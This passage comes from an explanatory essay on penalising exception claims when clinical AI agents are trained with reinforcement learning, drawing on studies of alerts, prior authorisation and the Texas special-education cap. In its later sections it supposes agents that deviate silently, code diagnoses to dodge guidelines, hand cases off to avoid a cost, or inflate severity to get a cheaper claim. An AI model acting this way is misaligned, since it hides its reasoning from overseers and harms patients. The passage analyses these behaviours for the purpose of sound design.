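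A developer could do the same with simulated patients, comparing attempts where the agent must follow the guideline to attempts where it may deviate, and give a bonus only where deviating helps. The simulation would have to score the patient's outcome, because if it scored agreement with the guideline, no deviation would appear to help.

### A cost per question in three simulated clinics

The closest clinical evidence comes from Murphy and Saenz, whose agents paid for each question they asked a patient. They trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks: deciding whether to renew a prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the intensity of a blood-thinning treatment. The agent starts with an incomplete case, asks about one finding at a time, and then commits to an action. Its reward is

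U − 0.03·n

where U scores the action against the patient's true condition and n is the number of questions.

| Task | Questions per case | Average reward | Average reward on high-risk cases | High-risk cases in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest or abdominal pain | 2.5 → 1.8 | 0.251 → 0.285 | 0.160 → 0.098 | 2 of 60 |
| Prescription renewal | 2.8 → 1.3 | 0.318 → 0.431 | 0.195 → 0.032 | 7 of 60 |
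| Blood thinner | 2.8 → 1.4 | −0.022 → −0.012 | 0.396 → 0.627 | 6 of 60 |

Each arrow runs from before reinforcement learning to after. Average reward rose on all three tasks, and the agents asked fewer questions. With the blood thinner, the share of attempts in which the agent asked just one question rose from 74% to 91%. Reward on high-risk patients fell on the first two tasks. It rose on the third because the agent treated patients more aggressively, which suits those at high risk of a clot, but the agent didn't find out which patients were at high risk.

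The cost alone doesn't justify asking so few questions. Murphy and Saenz knew every probability in their simulations, so they could calculate the best possible policy. For the pain task, that policy asks 3.9 questions on average at the same cost of 0.03 per question. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, it asks four questions, orders emergency treatment and earns 0.83. In half its attempts at that case, the trained agent asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and earned 0.17, although three more questions would have cost only 0.09 in total.

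Murphy and Saenz attribute the problem partly to the agent learning from a single score at the end. That score doesn't show which question changed the decision, while skipping a question always avoids a 0.03 penalty. Exception claims could have the same problem if the penalty is immediate and the benefit appears much later.

The evidence on high-risk patients is thin. The test set for the pain task had only two such cases, so the fall there is an illustration rather than an estimate. The renewal result rests on seven cases and one training run. Murphy and Saenz also used only one cost, so their results can't show how the damage varies with it. Questions also differ from exception claims, because a question gathers information before a decision and a claim changes the treatment. The finding that applies to both is that an agent can earn a higher average reward by cutting back on an action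 that carries a cost and mainly benefits a few patients.

An attempted fix gave the agent extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. On the pain task, this raised average reward to 0.313 and reward on high-risk cases to 0.157, about its level before training. The right amount of credit was hard to set. For the blood thinner, the best policy asks 2.8 questions, while the agent asked 1.2 when the weight on this credit was 0.03, 2.7 when it was 0.1, and 4.1 when it was 0.2.

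Another experiment tested whether training can restore a rare behaviour. Murphy and Saenz first taught a model from worked examples that excluded high-risk patients. The model never chose emergency treatment, so later training would have had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts. For each of 14 high-risk patients, at least one attempt in 12 was close to the best possible.

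Further training with the extra credit did not build on those successes. It raised the average reward on high-risk patients from −0.285 to 0.092, but only two of the 14 then had a near-optimal attempt. The agent had learned to avoid the worst outcomes without learning the right procedure. A developer therefore can't count on later training to recover a justified deviation that the agent makes only occasionally.

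### Alerts and written reasons

Studies of human clinicians can show whether a hurdle deters unjustified exceptions more than justified ones, but usually only indirectly, because few of them classified individual cases as justified or not.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked a dangerous drug combination at two Philadelphia hospitals. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A clinician who ordered both saw a message that the combination was prohibited except in urgent need. To go ahead, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the alert or to the usual practice,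 a phone call from a pharmacist.

Clinicians didn't repeat the order within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered one. The hospital's ethics board, which had at first doubted whether it was right to deny the control group the alert, stopped the trial early because of harm in the alert group. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment, and two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The records showed no infection or clot resulting from these delays.

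The alert affected 52 patients, so it delayed or prevented needed treatment for about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who took both drugs. The alert suppressed some justified orders, but the trial can't show whether it suppressed unjustified ones at a higher rate.

Most alerts seem to do better than this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found improved prescribing in almost all of them. It also mentions a rise in surgical infections after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

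Asking clinicians for a written reason is a milder hurdle, and its effects are less consistent. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 28 clinicians at a Chicago clinic to different combinations of three measures, one of which was a request to justify antibiotics for respiratory infections in the patient's record. If a clinician entered nothing, a note that no justification was given appeared in the record. For illnesses that don't call for antibiotics, prescribing fell from 22.2% of visits to 4.7% among clinicians who were asked for a reason. It fell at least as steeply, from 29.4% to 5.9%, among those who weren't asked.

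Persell and colleagues suspect that clinicians changed their habits because they knew they were in a study or picked up ideas from one another. With so little unnecessary prescribing left, a further effect would have been hard to detect. In a larger trial of the same measure, also published in 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues did find a reduction.

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) covered 22,616 patients with new pain at 48 practices. Every clinician who ordered an opioid saw a short guideline, and some also had to write a justification. The odds of an opioid prescription were 26% lower among clinicians who had to write a justification, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Monthly emails comparing clinicians with their colleagues reduced the odds by 40%.

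Clinicians went ahead with 88% of the opioid orders for which they saw the guideline. Kraemer and colleagues think most had decided before opening the order. Writing a sentence of explanation takes such a clinician very little effort, much as a per-exception cost of 0.5 would change nothing in the clinic. The trial counted all opioid prescriptions together, so it can't show whether the drop was in unjustified ones.

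### Prior authorisation

American insurers often refuse to pay for an expensive drug until the doctor has filled in a form explaining why the patient needs it. This requirement, called prior authorisation, combines a cost for each request, the paperwork, with a review. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studied it among Medicare patients on low incomes. Medicare had assigned many of them at random to drug plans that restricted different drugs, which allowed a fair comparison between patients who needed authorisation for a particular drug and patients who didn't.

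The requirement reduced use of a restricted drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients it deterred took another drug of the same class, and the other half took none.

The evidence on whether it deterred the right patients is mixed. Use fell less for drugs that usually bring large benefits, such as anticoagulants and antipsychotics, which suggests that doctors made more effort when the drug mattered more. But use fell more among patients with chronic conditions than among those without any, and more among older and non-white patients. Sicker patients found substitutes more often. Among people with five or more chronic conditions, 78.6% of the lost use went to another drug, compared with 37.9% among people with none. The effect on patients' health was too uncertain to call good or bad.

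The requirement reduced demand about as much as charging patients an extra $441 per prescription would have, though the paperwork cost far less. This may be partly because patients often learn about the form at the pharmacy and never go back to the doctor. An AI agent wouldn't lose claims this way, so a 3-point penalty should deter it more predictably than a form deters a doctor.

Brot and colleagues also cite research on physical therapy in which most of the benefit came from the review rather than the burden of applying. This supports basing the cost of an exception on a judge's opinion of the claim, if a good judge is available. But reviewers can suppress justified requests too. AcademyHealth (2026) cites a 2022 federal inquiry which found that 13% of the requests insurers had denied met Medicare's coverage rules.

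### A cap on special education

The best evidence on caps comes from schools in Texas. From the 2004–5 school year, the state's education agency told districts to have no more than 8.5% of their pupils in special education, when the average was about 13%. Districts above the target faced closer supervision, and those furthest above it could expect inspections. Ballis and Heath (2021), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, followed 227,555 pupils who had been in special education in fifth grade (about age 10 or 11). They compared districts that had to make large reductions with districts already near the target.

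In the average district, the policy raised a pupil's chance of losing special education by 3.7 percentage points. It lowered the chance of finishing high school by 2.0 points and of going to college by 1.2 points. Ballis and Heath estimate that pupils who lost their place because of the policy became about 52 points less likely to finish high school. This may partly be because pupils in special education can be excused from the final exam, but the largest falls were among pupils who would probably have taken it anyway.

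Schools mostly removed pupils with milder disabilities, just as an agent under a cap should give up its least valuable exceptions first. On average, these pupils still lost a great deal. The state had set the target so low that schools could meet it only by removing children who needed help, even though they gave priority to the most severely disabled. The invented clinic lost only 20 points by giving up its least valuable exceptions, because these small justified deviations happened to be worth so little.

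Texas also limited how far Black pupils could be over-represented in special education, and this had the opposite effect. Black pupils in districts under pressure to meet that limit became 2% more likely to finish high school and 4.6% more likely to go to college, according to Brookings' *Special education*, which summarises both studies. This is probably because schools had wrongly placed some of them in special education. A similar limit for Hispanic pupils had no such benefit.

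The overall target removed many children who belonged in special education, while the limit on over-representation seems to have removed mainly children who didn't. Similarly, a cap on one kind of claim by an agent could work better than an overall cap if audits show that false claims are mostly of that kind.

### Where suppressed deviations go

When an agent doesn't claim a legitimate exception, the simplest outcome is that it follows the guideline and the patient gets worse care. In the clinic, this loses 1 point for each small deviation missed and 10 for each large one. Half of the deterred Medicare patients took no drug in the class, and they may also have received worse care.

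The agent may instead deviate without saying so. The patient gets the right treatment, but the clinic's records don't show why, and nobody can check the agent's reasoning. The agent could also record a diagnosis that a different guideline covers. Persell and colleagues checked whether clinicians in their antibiotic trial had started to choose diagnoses that justify antibiotics, and found no sign of it. Kraemer and colleagues say that doctors may have changed their coding to avoid the opioid alert, but couldn't test for this.

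After the U.S. Department of Education sent monitors to Texas, Education Week (2018) reported that instead of providing special education, schools had moved struggling children into other support programmes, where some stayed for years without getting what they needed. Other districts used a disability law that gives families fewer rights. The number of children receiving some kind of help therefore fell by less than the number of special education places, but the help was often worse.

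A clinical agent could also hand the case to a clinician. This is safest for the patient and may be what the developer wants for difficult cases. But if the penalty for a handover is smaller than the penalty for claiming an exception, the agent will hand the case over even when it could resolve the case correctly itself. Suppose the handover penalty is 0.5 points, the agent gets credit for the result, and it expects the clinician to agree with it. The clinic's agent would then hand over all 200 cases in which it perceives a gain. At ten minutes per case, a clinician would spend about 33 hours a quarter on them.

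A fall in claims can mean that fewer patients are getting the treatment they need, that the agent is hiding its deviations, or that clinicians are doing more of the work. To tell these apart, the developer has to record what the agent did in every case, including those without a claim.

### Measuring what is missing

The most direct test uses simulated or past cases in which experts agree the agent should deviate. The *missed-exception rate* is the share of these cases in which it doesn't. Several experts should label each case, since clinicians and pharmacologists reviewing the same prescriptions agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. The test should count silent deviations and handovers separately, because the patient may still have received good care in those cases.

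The developer can then train copies of the agent at several costs, from the same starting point, and compare them. Each cost needs more than one training run. In Murphy and Saenz's pain task, one run in three lost the only high-risk case that the original model could sometimes handle. For the clinic's agent, the threshold rule predicts these results:

| Cost per claim | Justified deviations missed | Share of benefit lost | Large deviations missed |
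|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 or 3 | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| above 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A real agent that missed large deviations at a per-exception cost of 3 would be doing worse than the rule predicts. If a copy trained without the cost also missed them, the agent probably doesn't recognise these cases. If only the copy trained with the cost missed them, it has probably stopped attempting them.

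The missed-exception rate is the same at a cost of 1.5 as at a cost of 3, but the true total for patients is −140 at 1.5 and 280 at 3. False claims account for the entire difference. The test therefore also needs cases in which deviating is tempting but wrong, because without them an agent that claimed an exception for every patient would get a perfect score.

The developer should report severe cases separately and include enough of them. If an agent handles two severe cases correctly, its true miss rate could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. With no misses in 20 cases, the upper limit is 14%, and with none in 60 it is about 5%.

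How the developer counts successes also matters. Murphy and Saenz often report whether at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible result. An agent that gets a case right in only 20% of attempts would pass that test 93% of the time. In the prescription task, the trained agent passed it for every high-risk patient, even though its average reward on them had fallen by more than 80%. A real patient gets one attempt, so the average is the better guide to safety. The best-of-12 result is useful for checking whether the agent ever still makes the right claim.

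Once an agent is treating real patients, the developer can look for suppressed deviations by reviewing the records of patients who return. Persell and colleagues checked the records of patients who returned with a bacterial infection within 30 days. If the first clinician hadn't prescribed an antibiotic, a doctor judged whether one might have helped, without knowing which measures that clinician had received. The developer could do the same review for cases where an agent complied. It would miss patients who went elsewhere or whose harm took longer to appear.

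### Exempting some exceptions from the cost

The developer could set the cost to zero for exceptions that software can verify. In the antibiotic trial, the guideline didn't apply to patients with conditions such as heart failure or cirrhosis, and the alert didn't appear if their records listed one. With a cost of 3, exempting the clinic's 20 large exceptions would change nothing if the agent already claims them all. It would help if the agent had stopped claiming them, because training is less likely to eliminate claims that have no cost.

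An exemption also lets the developer set a higher cost for all other claims. If a false claim looks worth 12 points to the agent, no single cost for all claims does better than a ban. If the 20 large exceptions are exempt and other claims have a cost of 13, the total is 200.

Like an exemption from a cap, this exemption is safe only if it depends on record entries the agent can't write. In this example, it does more harm than good if more than 66 of the 140 false claims pass as exempt.

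An exemption can also be too narrow, or clinicians may not use it. In the warfarin trial, clinicians used the exemption for preventing pneumonia only seven times, and one of the four patients whose treatment was delayed or omitted missed a preventive antibiotic despite the exemption.

### Introducing the cost gradually

Another approach is to start training with no cost, let the agent learn which deviations are beneficial, and then raise the cost in steps. By the time the cost reached 3, the clinic's agent would already have learned the value of its large and medium exceptions.

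If the per-exception cost starts low and rises during training, the agent would also learn to make false claims, because it could practice them many times before the cost was high enough to discourage them. The developer should therefore do this training only with simulated patients and release the agent after the cost has reached its final level.

In Murphy and Saenz's prescription task, the agent learned from worked examples to ask careful questions before it began reinforcement learning. The results suggest that such habits may not last. Partway through reinforcement learning, the version with extra credit for useful questions still earned 0.205 on high-risk patients, slightly more than at the start, but by the end it earned 0.043. A developer who stopped testing when the cost reached 3 could miss a decline like this.

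Keeping some exception claims in the training data throughout may help. The method that trained agents to call tools less often required at least two attempts at each question without tools. A developer could do the reverse and require at least one attempt with an exception claim for every simulated patient who needs one. Adding more of these patients would also give the agent more practice. But if half the simulated patients needed an exception, the agent might learn to expect exceptions far more often than the clinic's 6%, so the last stage of training should use a realistic mix.

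### Charging less in severe cases

Lowering the cost of exceptions for severe cases helps protect the patients with most to lose only when the agent is unsure. If the agent is certain, a gain of 10 already exceeds a cost of 3. In the earlier example of an uncertain exception, a cost of 3 raised the certainty the agent needs from 23% to 46%. A cost of 1 would raise it only to 31%.

The agent can abuse the lower cost by describing ordinary cases as severe. If it could do this freely in the clinic, every false claim would look worth 2 points and cost 1. All 140 false claims would return, and the total would fall from 280 to −140. A cost of 2.5 for severe cases would still deter these claims, but it would lower the required certainty only to 42%. To set a lower cost safely, the developer needs a measure of severity that the agent can't influence, such as vital signs from a monitor or a triage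 nurse's assessment.
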